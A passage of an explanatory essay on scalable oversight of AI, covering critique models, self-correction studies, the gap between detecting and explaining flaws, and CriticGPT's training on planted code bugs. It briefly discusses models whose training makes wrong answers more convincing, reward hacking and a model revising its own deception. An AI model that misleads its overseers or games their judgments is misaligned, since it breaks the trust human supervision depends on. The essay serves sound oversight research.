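The answers did become harder to criticise. Labellers found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' answers, but in fewer than 70% of the best models' answers. Even among these flawed answers, a given critic wrote fewer helpful critiques when a larger model had written the answer. But larger models were also better critics, and this effect was stronger, so they wrote helpful critiques for a larger share of their own flawed answers.

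If this trend held in general, it would greatly help scalable oversight, because each new model would come with a critic able to expose its mistakes. But Saunders and colleagues wrote that they had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". The trend was also less clear on the four artificial tasks they tested, such as adding six-digit numbers, where a program can check both the answer and the critique.

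They also did not know whether it would persist after both the answerer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. That doubt looks justified in hindsight, because reinforcement learning made wrong answers more convincing in Wen and colleagues' experiments, and none of the five summary models had gone through it. Labellers decided which critiques were helpful, so part of the improvement could come from larger models writing more persuasive critiques. The experiment on planted flaws cannot rule this out for the trend because it tested only the best model.

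Labellers found the best model's critiques helpful more often than those of a model like InstructGPT that had no training in critique, but much less often than critiques written by people. Saunders and colleagues were still surprised by how well the InstructGPT-style model did when they asked it for a critique.

### Using a critique to revise the answer

Saunders and colleagues also gave critiques back to the model and asked it to rewrite its summary. They compared this with direct refinement, in which the model tries to improve the summary without a critique. Since some summaries needed no changes, they used the model's flaw score to choose between the rewrite and the original.

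Small models' summaries improved little, whether the models refined them directly or from a critique. When the researchers removed the option of keeping the original summary, small models did exceptionally badly at rewriting from a critique. Large models improved their summaries both ways. Refining from a critique seemed to give better results than direct refinement, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score.

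Writing several critiques takes extra computing power, however, so a fair comparison gives other methods the same amount. Best-of-8, in which the model writes eight new summaries and keeps the one with the lowest flaw score, did about as well as refinement with the best of eight critiques. Refining the same summary directly eight times and keeping the best version appeared to do better still. Large models could therefore use critiques, but using a discriminator to pick the best of several attempts was at least as effective. The same paper found that models could detect some flaws they did not put into words, which may be part of the reason.

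### Models that read their own critiques

Many later papers followed this second use, in which the critique goes back to a model and no person needs to read it. Six months after the summary critics, *Constitutional AI* trained a harmless assistant in two stages, the first using self-critique and the second using a model's comparisons. In its example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. Researchers then ask the model how its response is harmful, and it writes that hacking the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, it advises against the hacking.

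Anthropic repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, each time picking one of 16 written principles at random. It then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the revised responses and ordinary helpful ones.

Anthropic also tried asking models to revise their responses without critiquing them first. For small models, this made the revised responses more harmful. For large ones it made no noticeable difference. The critiques from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. One likely explanation is that the model didn't need a good critique because the revision request already includes an instruction to remove harmful content. Anthropic kept the critiques anyway because they might make the model's reasoning more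 transparent.

Removing harmful advice turned out to be much easier than correcting faulty reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to solve a problem, review their solution and answer again. On a sample of 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that thirty days of yogurt cost $75, but when asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in its calculation. Accuracy also fell with more neutral instructions that allowed for the answer being correct.

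Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues found that several of these studies had used the correct answers to stop the model revising as soon as it was right. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. But the model is of little use if the correct answers are already known. Without them, the model has to recognise when its answer is right, and the models in these tests could not do this reliably. Huang and colleagues suggested that harmful content is different because models can judge well whether a response is inappropriate.

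They also tested multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds and nine responses, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a simple majority vote over nine independent answers. This is weak evidence about debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, because these copies had no judge to convince and gained nothing by exposing one another's errors. It does show that models can do worse when they read one another's work than when they work separately.

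### What reasoning models changed

The title of another 2023 paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, gives its finding, though the models could correct an error only if told where it was. Researchers then began to train models directly in self-correction, as in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The reasoning models that followed write out long working before they answer, and much of it looks like self-critique, with remarks such as "wait, let me check that".

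*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to problems from five maths datasets. Over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The reflections made up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures exclude any mistakes the models corrected before giving a first complete answer.

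*FoE* (2026) also found that reasoning models correct very few of their errors by reflecting. Sometimes a model only appeared to correct itself, changing the wording but continuing with the same faulty logic. Part of the problem may be how models check their work. When *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) prompted models to reflect more thoroughly, they corrected 69.3% of the cases in which self-correction had previously failed.

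Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether revising an answer helps. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to match an answer to a maths question with the reasoning behind it, then let them revise. People's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. DeepSeek-R1 went from 94.8% to 95.3%, which was no better than answering afresh, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

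The five main models changed their wrong answers far more often than their right ones, so they had some ability to detect their errors, but they often replaced one wrong answer with another. When the researchers told each model whether its first answer was correct, all five scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when revising unaided. Much of this gain came from leaving correct answers alone. GPT-4o fixed 33.4% of the answers it was told were wrong, about what random guessing among the other three options would achieve.

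Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found much larger gains on some tasks. The largest were on the type of logic problem that Saunders and colleagues had also used, in which the model has to make every clause of a formula true. Mistral Large solved 35% of these at first and 65% after reviewing its answers, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100%. The models almost never replaced a correct solution with a wrong one. Gains were smaller and less consistent on general reasoning questions. On one multiple-choice set, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

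A model can discover that its solution to a formula fails by checking the formula clause by clause. Tao and colleagues argue that a model that rereads its own answer receives no new information and so cannot become less uncertain about the truth, but that would hold for a reasoner that had already drawn every conclusion the question allows, which a real model has not. A second look therefore helps most where checking is much easier than solving, which is also when a critique helps a judge. However, Stav and colleagues did not compare their gains with a majority vote or another use of the same computing power, so a second look may not be the best use of it. Neither paper covers the strongest models of late 2026.

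### Why helping a judge is a different job

A critique used only to improve an answer can be wrong, as Anthropic's often were, provided that the revision is good. But a judge who believes a wrong critique may reject good work, and in RLHF that rejection becomes part of the training data. A critique written for a judge therefore has to be true, and the judge has to be able to tell that it is.

A rater who learns from a critique that the file function opens /safedir_private/keys.txt can reject the program even if no available model can write a correct one. If the model instead repairs the function before anyone sees it, the user gets a better program, but the rater is no better prepared for the next flaw, which the model may fail to repair.

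Self-correction also offers little protection against a model that was rewarded in training for misleading people, since the model would be revising its own deception. OpenAI gave this as a reason to build assistants that are as capable as the models they help human judges supervise.

The two uses also differ in who checks the critique. In unaided self-correction, one model writes the answer, criticises it and decides whether the criticism is right, so the same misunderstanding can affect all three steps. In the summary experiment, labellers could check the critique against the passage. For example, one misleading answer said that soldiers took away the mother of a girl called Yafa, and the model's critique said that they had taken her father. The failures of self-correction in 2023 are therefore not direct evidence against critics that help people. They do show that a model asked to find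 problems will readily report one in a correct answer, and a judge who cannot look up the facts has no better way to reject that complaint than the model had.

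## Whether a model can explain the flaws it detects

Saunders and colleagues trained a summary model that could signal a bad answer either with a flaw score, as a discriminator, or with a written critique. A judge can check a critique but has to trust a score, so the researchers measured whether the model could explain in its critiques the flaws it detected as a discriminator. The same model had learned both tasks, so any shortfall could not come from pairing a strong discriminator with a weaker critic.

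### Three measures on one scale

Answers, scores and critiques are different kinds of output, so comparing them requires a common measure. Saunders and colleagues used the quality of the answer a user would end up with. The model writes N answers to the same question, and each skill is used separately to pick one.

- G, for generator (the answerer), is the average quality of an answer when nobody picks.
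- D, for discriminator, is the average quality when the answer with the lowest flaw score wins.
- C, for critique, is the average quality when critiques decide. The model criticises each answer, a person marks each critique as valid or not and rates how severe the problem is, and the answer with the mildest criticism wins. An invalid critique counts as the mildest of all.

Picking between answers to the same question also avoids a problem with plain accuracy. A discriminator could look accurate just by recognising hard questions, which the answerer usually gets wrong, without detecting any flaw in the answer.

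Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct and it writes two independent answers to each question. Both are wrong 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so even a perfect chooser gets a correct answer only 84% of the time. Both are right 36% of the time. The choice matters only in the remaining 48% of pairs, which contain one right and one wrong answer. The values for C and D in this table are invented.

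| Who picks | Mixed pairs in which the correct answer wins | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or a coin flip (G) | 50% | 60% |
| Critiques checked by a person (C, invented) | 75% | 72% |
| The discriminator (D, invented) | 87.5% | 78% |
| A perfect chooser | 100% | 84% |

D minus G, which measures how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, is 18 points here. C minus G, the benefit of showing the model's critiques to a person, is 12 points. The discriminator-critique gap, D minus C, is the remaining 6 points, or one mixed pair in eight. In those pairs, the flaw score would have led to the right choice but the critiques did not. The critic may have missed the flaw in the bad answer, or it may have made a complaint about the good one that the person accepted.

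Because summaries are rarely just right or wrong, Saunders and colleagues measured them partly by win rate. Labellers compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one from the same model, and a tie counted as half a win. G is then 50% by definition, and with two summaries to choose from, D and C cannot exceed 75%. This is because the chosen summary is compared with a random one of the same two. Half the time they are the same summary, which is a tie, and the other half a perfect chooser wins, so the win rate is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 75%. For N summaries the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2N). With two summaries, a win rate of 60% is therefore 10 of the 25 percentage points available above G.

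When answers are simply right or wrong, ties are common, which lowers the maximum win rate. The win rate is then (1 + accuracy after choosing − G) / 2. In the example, a perfect chooser would have a win rate of (1 + 0.84 − 0.60) / 2, or 62%.

### What the 2022 models showed

Both the discriminator and the critiques improved on an unaided answer, except on tasks that a model could not do at all. On summaries, the discriminator scored higher than the critiques, and the gap stayed about the same across all five models because larger models improved at both. OpenAI concluded that the models could detect "some problems that they can't or don't articulate" and called reducing the gap a priority.

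People chose better when they reviewed eight critiques of each summary than when they saw only the one that the model scored as most helpful. They still seemed to choose less well than the discriminator.

The artificial tasks gave mixed results. The gap was positive on logical formulas, even though critiques of those are especially easy to check. It was negative on adding six-digit numbers and on multiple-choice reading questions, so choosing by critique worked better than choosing by flaw score. Saunders and colleagues also listed sorting words alphabetically as a task with a negative gap.

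The gap can be negative because C includes help from whoever checks the critiques, so a negative gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model can explain flaws it can't detect. In one addition problem, the model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. A valid critique must name a wrong digit and give its correct value. Here, the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The critic has to write a critique even if it has no idea whether the sum is wrong, and its guess may happen to be correct. The checker rejects every complaint about a correct sum, so a confirmed guess proves that the answer is wrong. The critic therefore has its guesses checked against the truth, while the discriminator must score the answer without help.

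Saunders and colleagues regarded this as a real advantage of involving a person. They suspected D would come out ahead on these tasks if the model's own helpfulness score replaced the checker, but they did not test it. They expected the advantage of involving a person to be small for large models, which should easily learn to predict which critiques a person would accept.

The gap on summaries is also an imperfect measure of the flaws a model detects but does not explain. A discriminator may give an answer a high flaw score because the writing style matches that of a labeller whose answers are often flawed. The score would then not reflect any specific flaw that the critic could explain. The labellers whose judgments served as the ground truth also missed many flaws, including planted ones.

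Saunders and colleagues also ran a test close to the two-move debate of Irving and colleagues. They took pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and tried to pick out the honest one using either the discriminator or critiques. For the critique method, the model wrote several critiques of each summary, and the helpfulness score of the strongest critique counted against that summary. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques but seemed to level off below the discriminator's. The researchers concluded that a naive two-step debate would not work as well as ordinary RLHF on this task. They cautioned that the helpfulness score might favour nitpicks over severe flaws, and that critiques should matter more when people find the answers hard to judge.

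### Why an unexplained flaw matters

If the discriminator chooses better, a developer could train the answerer on its score, without critiques. But a discriminator can learn people's blind spots from their labels. Saunders and colleagues imagined a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Labellers would mark the vulnerable code as safe, and the discriminator would learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the vulnerability, because people could confirm it once someone pointed it out.

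A score is also hard to audit. Suppose a discriminator gives the file function a high flaw score. It may have detected the faulty path check, or it may give high scores to short functions in general. A rater who sees only the number can't tell which.

If C falls short of G, the model can write better answers than it can justify, so its critiques will not always show people why a worse answer is worse. The worse answer may then earn just as much reward, which encourages reward hacking. Closing the gap between D and C is more ambitious, because the model would have to explain every flaw it can detect.

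Some flaws may be impossible for a model to explain, even when it can detect them. Similarly, most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that their approach cannot expose a bad answer when the model can't put the problem into words. They thought this might be a core difficulty of alignment, and that the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them might remain large after much more work on critics.

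A model may also leave a flaw unexplained because it was never trained to explain that kind of flaw. The summary critic was trained only to imitate critiques written by labellers. Better training could fix this, but it might not help if the model's knowledge cannot be put into words. The 2022 results cannot distinguish between these two causes.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

No later study appears to have repeated the three measurements on newer models, so there is no direct evidence on whether the gap has closed. Indirect evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests it hasn't, at least on tasks where a model can reach the right verdict without finding the flaw.

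Some benchmarks could not have shown a gap between detecting flaws and explaining them, because they treated the two abilities as one. *CriticBench* (2024) measured critique ability by a model's verdicts on answers, partly because reliable human grading of critiques is expensive. *RealCritic* (2025) objected that this method counts a poor critique as good whenever its verdict is right. *RealCritic* instead scores a critique by whether it leads to a better solution.

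Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach a correct verdict but explain it badly. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, they asked models which of two answers was better and compared the models' critiques with human-written ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique for 26.1% of its correct choices, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for 33.6%. In the same study, correct answers to maths problems almost never came with invalid solutions.

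Two models can make the same choice and give very different reasons for it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred the second of two sets. The larger model found that the first set broke the limit and never named the product. The smaller one praised the second set's emojis and the heading that labeled it as under 100 characters.

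Across the tests, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 but identified almost 50% fewer of the reasons people gave. The best of 19 models identified only about 40% of people's reasons. This figure probably understates what the models could explain, since each could list only a fixed number of reasons and a valid reason received no credit if no person had mentioned it.

Software vulnerabilities provide a firmer test, because the fix shows what was wrong. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, gave ten models 114 real vulnerabilities along with the repaired versions of the same code. The models gave a wrong explanation for 30.3% of their correct verdicts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled a function as vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and described the line with the real bug as good practice. A developer who followed that report would probably leave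 the bug in place.

*DREA* (2026) found the same problem in newer models. Depending on the model and set-up, 26% to 55% of correct detections had flawed explanations. GPT-5.2 explained 74% of its correct detections properly when it saw only the function, and 68% when it could explore the surrounding code. The second figure is lower partly because the model found more vulnerabilities with that access, and the extra ones tended to be harder to explain.

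A correct verdict can be luck, so these percentages do not measure the discriminator-critique gap. A judge that knows the answer to half of all two-way questions and flips a coin for the rest will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Such guessing is enough to produce figures like those for preference judgments. This explanation also fits the maths result, since a model is unlikely to guess the answer to a problem with many possible answers.

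Models sometimes correctly reject flawed work without finding the flaw. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports that models make the same mistakes when reasoning about code whether or not the vulnerability is present, which suggests that they flag code because it resembles vulnerable code. In a transcript from *ProofVerifier* (2026), a model decides to look for an error in a geometry proof, says that one step has an "incorrect derivation" without showing why, and correctly rejects the proof. Training the model to explain itself more fully would not help if it never found the error.

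### Information that does not reach the verdict

A verdict can also leave out information that the model has. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions. It measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. On average, the probes found 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best of the methods based on the models' outputs, such as asking a model whether an answer was true. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

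*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) applied probes to models that judge answers, using comparisons in which the worse answer looks better. The verdicts of 50 open models agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, while probes of the same models reached 84.6%. Much of that difference may be trivial, because always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this set. With the influence of length and other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

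The models therefore held some information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. The advantage disappeared on two tasks in which the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model used it to reach its verdict. Neither probe study shows that a critic could have turned the information into a specific complaint, because a probe can succeed by picking up the kind of vague, statistical signal that Saunders and colleagues feared nobody could put into words.

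Detecting a flaw is sometimes harder than explaining it. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on recommendation requests that rest on a faulty premise. On average, the models detected only 52% of the faulty premises, but most could locate the problem and respond sensibly once they had detected it. This is compatible with the worse results for code, because stating which premise is false is probably much easier than tracing how a vulnerability arises across several functions.

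Training on explanations improves them. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that rewarding a model only for correct verdicts made its reasons match people's less well over time. Also rewarding it for giving the reasons people gave raised the match from 25% to 37% and made its verdicts more accurate. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to state which earlier step each step of its reasoning depended on. When told which type of vulnerability to look for, it scored 78.9%, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 76.1%. At least part of the problem is therefore that training rewards models for their verdicts and not for their reasons.

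The quality of the reasons also affects the models trained with these judges. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the match between a reward model's reasons and reference explanations helped predict the results of RLHF, even after controlling for the accuracy of its verdicts.

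## CriticGPT and bugs in ChatGPT's code, 2024

OpenAI's 2022 summary critic learned to write critiques by imitating labellers. In 2024 the company used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, for the harder job of reviewing code that ChatGPT had written. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explained how they built and tested it.

CriticGPT reads a question and the program that answers it, then writes a critique made up of comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the program. The questions and programs came from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues selected responses that were at least half Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. They chose code partly because people can more easily settle whether a bug is real than whether a complaint about a conversation is valid. Another reason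 was that OpenAI planned to have AI systems do much of its alignment research, which would probably involve a lot of programming.

### Planting a bug

Saunders and colleagues had used planted flaws to test whether their critic helped people. McAleese and colleagues also used planted flaws as their main source of training data. They had contractors insert bugs into programs ChatGPT had written, a step they called tampering.

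In the paper's illustration, a user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's function creates a new empty list n times. A contractor changes one line so that the function creates a single empty list and repeats it n times. All n entries are then the same list, so if a program adds the number 5 to the first, it also appears in the others. A rater who only prints the result will not notice the bug, because both versions return n empty lists.

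The contractor then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review, explaining that the line "creates multiple references to the same list".

The bugs also had to be hard to find. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors access to an existing critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. If it found the bug every time, the contractor had to plant a subtler one. This rule would still let through many bugs that the critic usually finds. For example, a critic that finds a bug 70% of the time has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of missing it at least once in three independent attempts. The researchers didn't enforce the rule strictly either, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both themselves and the critics to find. They updated the contractors' critic twice, so contractors had to get many bugs past ChatGPT and many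 others past an early version of CriticGPT.

### From rankings to a trained critic

After planting the bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one drawn from the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors tended to overrate their own critique, though they occasionally rated a model's as more helpful or more thorough.

Contractors scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated bug (labelled a "fake problem" on the form), whether it was concise, and how good it was overall compared with the others. McAleese and colleagues asked about these separately because critiques can be good and bad in different ways. For example, one critique may describe a serious bug correctly but also make a false claim, while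 another makes two minor complaints that are both true. Contractors were instructed to favour accurate, thorough and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

The only complaint in one of the paper's sample critiques of the list function is that the name "n_lists" is not very descriptive. The contractor knows without studying the program again that this critique missed the bug.

The rest of the method was ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers and a reward model trained on the contractors' overall ratings. Finding the planted bug raised the reward only indirectly, because contractors who knew about the bug gave better ratings to critiques that caught it. CriticGPT's reward was therefore based on predicted ratings of its usefulness, as in recursive reward modelling. ChatGPT could not reply to the critiques and was not penalized when CriticGPT found a bug.

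Data collection took several months. Based on the token counts in the paper, the training set contained about 7,300 altered programs, 5,700 unaltered ones, and 45,000 model-written critiques.

### Why planted bugs made better training data

McAleese and colleagues gave several reasons for not relying on critiques of unmodified ChatGPT programs, though these would have been simpler to collect. Many programs have no serious bug, so a critic learns little from them. When a critique contains an obscure claim, the contractor may not be able to tell whether it is true. If every critique misses the same bug, the contractor may miss it too. Contractors can also end up ranking critiques by style when they have little else to go on.

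Two contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the program was an ordinary low-rated one from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed much more often when the program had a planted bug and they could see a description of it. They also agreed more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated bug.

Critics trained only on untouched programs did far worse at finding bugs, whether a contractor had planted the bug or ChatGPT had made it. GPT-4 rather than people graded this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the contractors' disagreements had produced a worse reward model and therefore a worse critic.

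Existing collections of bugs would also have provided known errors to check critiques against, but their code might not resemble ChatGPT's. When a bug is planted in a program ChatGPT wrote, all the code except the edit is still ChatGPT's.

The planted bugs reflected contractors' ideas of what a subtle bug is, and CriticGPT learned to look for the kinds they tended to plant. Its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

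An answer key also covers only the planted bug. The program in the paper's illustration has a second function that should reverse a list, but as printed it returns the list in its original order without the last item. This may be a mistake in the illustration. If the real data contained such a bug, a critique that reported only the failed reversal would be correct but would still get the lowest mark for catching the planted bug.

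### Searching for a longer critique

Reinforcement learning led CriticGPT to make fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but CriticGPT could also miss more of the natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore added Force Sampling Beam Search, a search step that runs each time the critic reviews a program and needs no further training.

1. The search inserts the symbol that opens a quotation from the code, so that the critic has to pick out a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions of its critique from there.
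2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the end of each surviving critique and inserts the opening symbol again, which forces the critic to comment on another passage. The critic writes four continuations of each, making eight new critiques.
4. The search repeats the last two steps until it has completed four rounds.

The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 28. The search then picks the one with the highest value of

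reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

The length modifier is a number that the researchers set in advance. Raising it favours critiques with more comments.

As an invented example, suppose the search has produced three critiques of the altered list program, which contains the planted bug and the failed reversal. Critique A reports only the planted bug. Critique B reports both bugs. Critique C reports both, complains about the function's name, and wrongly claims that the function crashes when n is 0, when it actually returns an empty list.

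| Critique | Highlighted passages | Reward-model score | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.5 | Total with modifier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: planted bug only | 1 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| B: both bugs | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | **2.8** | 3.8 |
| C: both bugs, a hallucinated bug and a nitpick | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | **4.4** |

With a modifier of 0, the search picks A and the rater doesn't learn about the failed reversal. At 0.5 it picks B, which is the best of the three. At 1 it picks C, because the two extra comments add 2 points and lower the reward model's score by only 1.4. The modifier adds as much for a false comment as for a true one, so the search depends on the reward model to tell them apart.

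McAleese and colleagues tried four settings for CriticGPT, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four or five highlighted passages. They used the four-passage setting for most of their results. Longer critiques covered more of the serious problems but also contained more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. Similarly, models that hallucinated more bugs tended to catch more real ones.

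McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for RLHF, where missed and hallucinated bugs both distort the ratings. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect a separate set of assisted ratings at each setting and train on it, which the researchers considered too expensive.

They also ran the search with ChatGPT writing the critiques and CriticGPT's reward model scoring them. This made ChatGPT's critiques more thorough, but they never became as free of false claims as CriticGPT's could be.

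### CriticGPT and paid reviewers

The researchers tested the critics on planted bugs kept out of training and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had described. For comparison, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult manuals.

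Other contractors then ranked the critiques. They had a description of the known bug but did not know who or what had written each critique. The table shows how often they preferred the first critic to the second, counting a tie as half a win.

| Bugs | Comparison | First critic preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | CriticGPT and an unaided person | over 80% |
| Natural | CriticGPT and an unaided person | 62.8% |
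| Natural | CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| Natural | A person with CriticGPT and an unaided person | 60.4% |

The figures for natural bugs have a margin of error of two to three points at 69% confidence. At the usual 95%, the margins would be about twice as wide, but all three results would still be clearly above 50%.

The result for natural bugs is smaller but more informative. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, which were also harder for people to find. The natural bugs were easier to find and less severe, and a person had already caught every one of them, so the test was hardly biased against people. But it therefore left out the bugs that nobody had caught, which matter most for scalable oversight.

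McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to find out why they fell short. The main reason was that people made fewer comments. Many also lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot. If too few comments were the biggest problem, reviewers with stronger reasons to be thorough might have closed part of the gap. The researchers thought some people could surely beat the models, but said the contractors who wrote these critiques were representative of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers.

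### How much the training added

ChatGPT, with no special training in critique, also caught far more planted bugs than the contractors did. Much of CriticGPT's ability therefore came from GPT-4.

To measure the effect of critic training, McAleese and colleagues trained a series of smaller models, the smallest with about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, and models trained as critics missed fewer than models of the same size trained as ChatGPT. The researchers extended the trend for the ChatGPT models and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match CriticGPT, even when CriticGPT ran without its search step.

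This is a rough extrapolation and applies only to planted bugs. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search could be less thorough than the public version of ChatGPT, which had trained on far more data and with more compute. Compared with a ChatGPT trained on a similar budget, CriticGPT was more thorough on natural bugs and made fewer false claims.

The planted bugs also provided new evidence on whether models can explain the flaws they detect. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. Small ones struggled, which confirmed that the bugs weren't obvious. Among the 10% of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. This seems to be the opposite of the 2022 result on summaries, where the discriminator did better than the critiques.

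The two tasks are not equally hard, though. A critic can make several complaints and succeeds if any of them matches a known bug, while the discriminator must give a single verdict. The 54% also does not measure how often the critics complained about correct programs. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded only that training a discriminator is not enough to bring out everything a model knows, and they did not measure the gap.

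### People and the critic together

In the experiments with human and critic teams, contractors started with a critique CriticGPT had written and could edit it freely. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded comments or added new ones.

The teams wrote much more thorough critiques than people working alone, with fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own critiques. The search could also reduce false claims, but only by making critiques less thorough. No search setting let CriticGPT match the teams' thoroughness with as few false claims.

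OpenAI summed this up in its announcement by saying that people with CriticGPT outperform those without it 60% of the time. This figure measures how often their critiques were preferred, not whether they judged ChatGPT's programs more accurately. Against the critiques of unaided people, the teams' critiques were preferred 60.4% of the time and CriticGPT's own 62.8%, which is too close to rank them. The contractors mostly contributed by deleting bad comments, which helps only if they can tell which comments are bad.

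In one example, CriticGPT reviewed a short function for opening files. It correctly warned that someone could get past the function's folder check by using a similarly named folder. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading, which it said might create vulnerabilities or restrictions, although the user had never asked to write to a file. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that this critique overstated the less important issues.

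McAleese and colleagues also showed CriticGPT's critique of a program that encrypts and decrypts text. The critique included comments that the program imported a library under a risky name and didn't check whether someone had altered the message. The researchers noted that at least one of the comments described a hallucinated bug, but they did not say which. A contractor who doesn't know the library would have to look it up. In a debate, an opponent could have challenged the false comment.

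Experience with later critics suggests that expertise doesn't remove this difficulty. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025), who devised CriticGPT's search step, reported that OpenAI had hired very experienced engineers to evaluate review comments, but they still found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs. Trębacz had the same trouble with familiar code, and more than once took an hour to discover that a comment that had looked wrong was right. Checking a reported bug can therefore be slow, even if it may well be easier than finding the bug.

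CriticGPT produced fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues wrote that the absolute rate was "still quite high".

### Problems in "flawless" answers

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed a large number of ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless". Most of them did not involve code, so the test also showed whether CriticGPT's training carried over to other tasks. The researchers generated one critique of each answer, without the search step. If CriticGPT reported a problem, the answer went to a human reviewer who could see the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was bad enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

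CriticGPT therefore found hundreds of real problems in answers that had passed as perfect. But the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% comes from re-rating "flawless" answers that no critic had selected, so the fourfold difference does not measure how much a critique helps a reviewer. If CriticGPT had reported problems in half of all the answers, for example, answers with confirmed problems would make up 12% of the total. Because these answers had no planted flaws, some reviewers may also have believed false complaints.

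Choosing which answers to check again may be useful in itself for a company with a limited budget for reviewers. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to find a problem, and came across fewer hallucinated problems, if they started with the answers whose critiques had the highest reward-model scores.

### Whether critiques led to better verdicts

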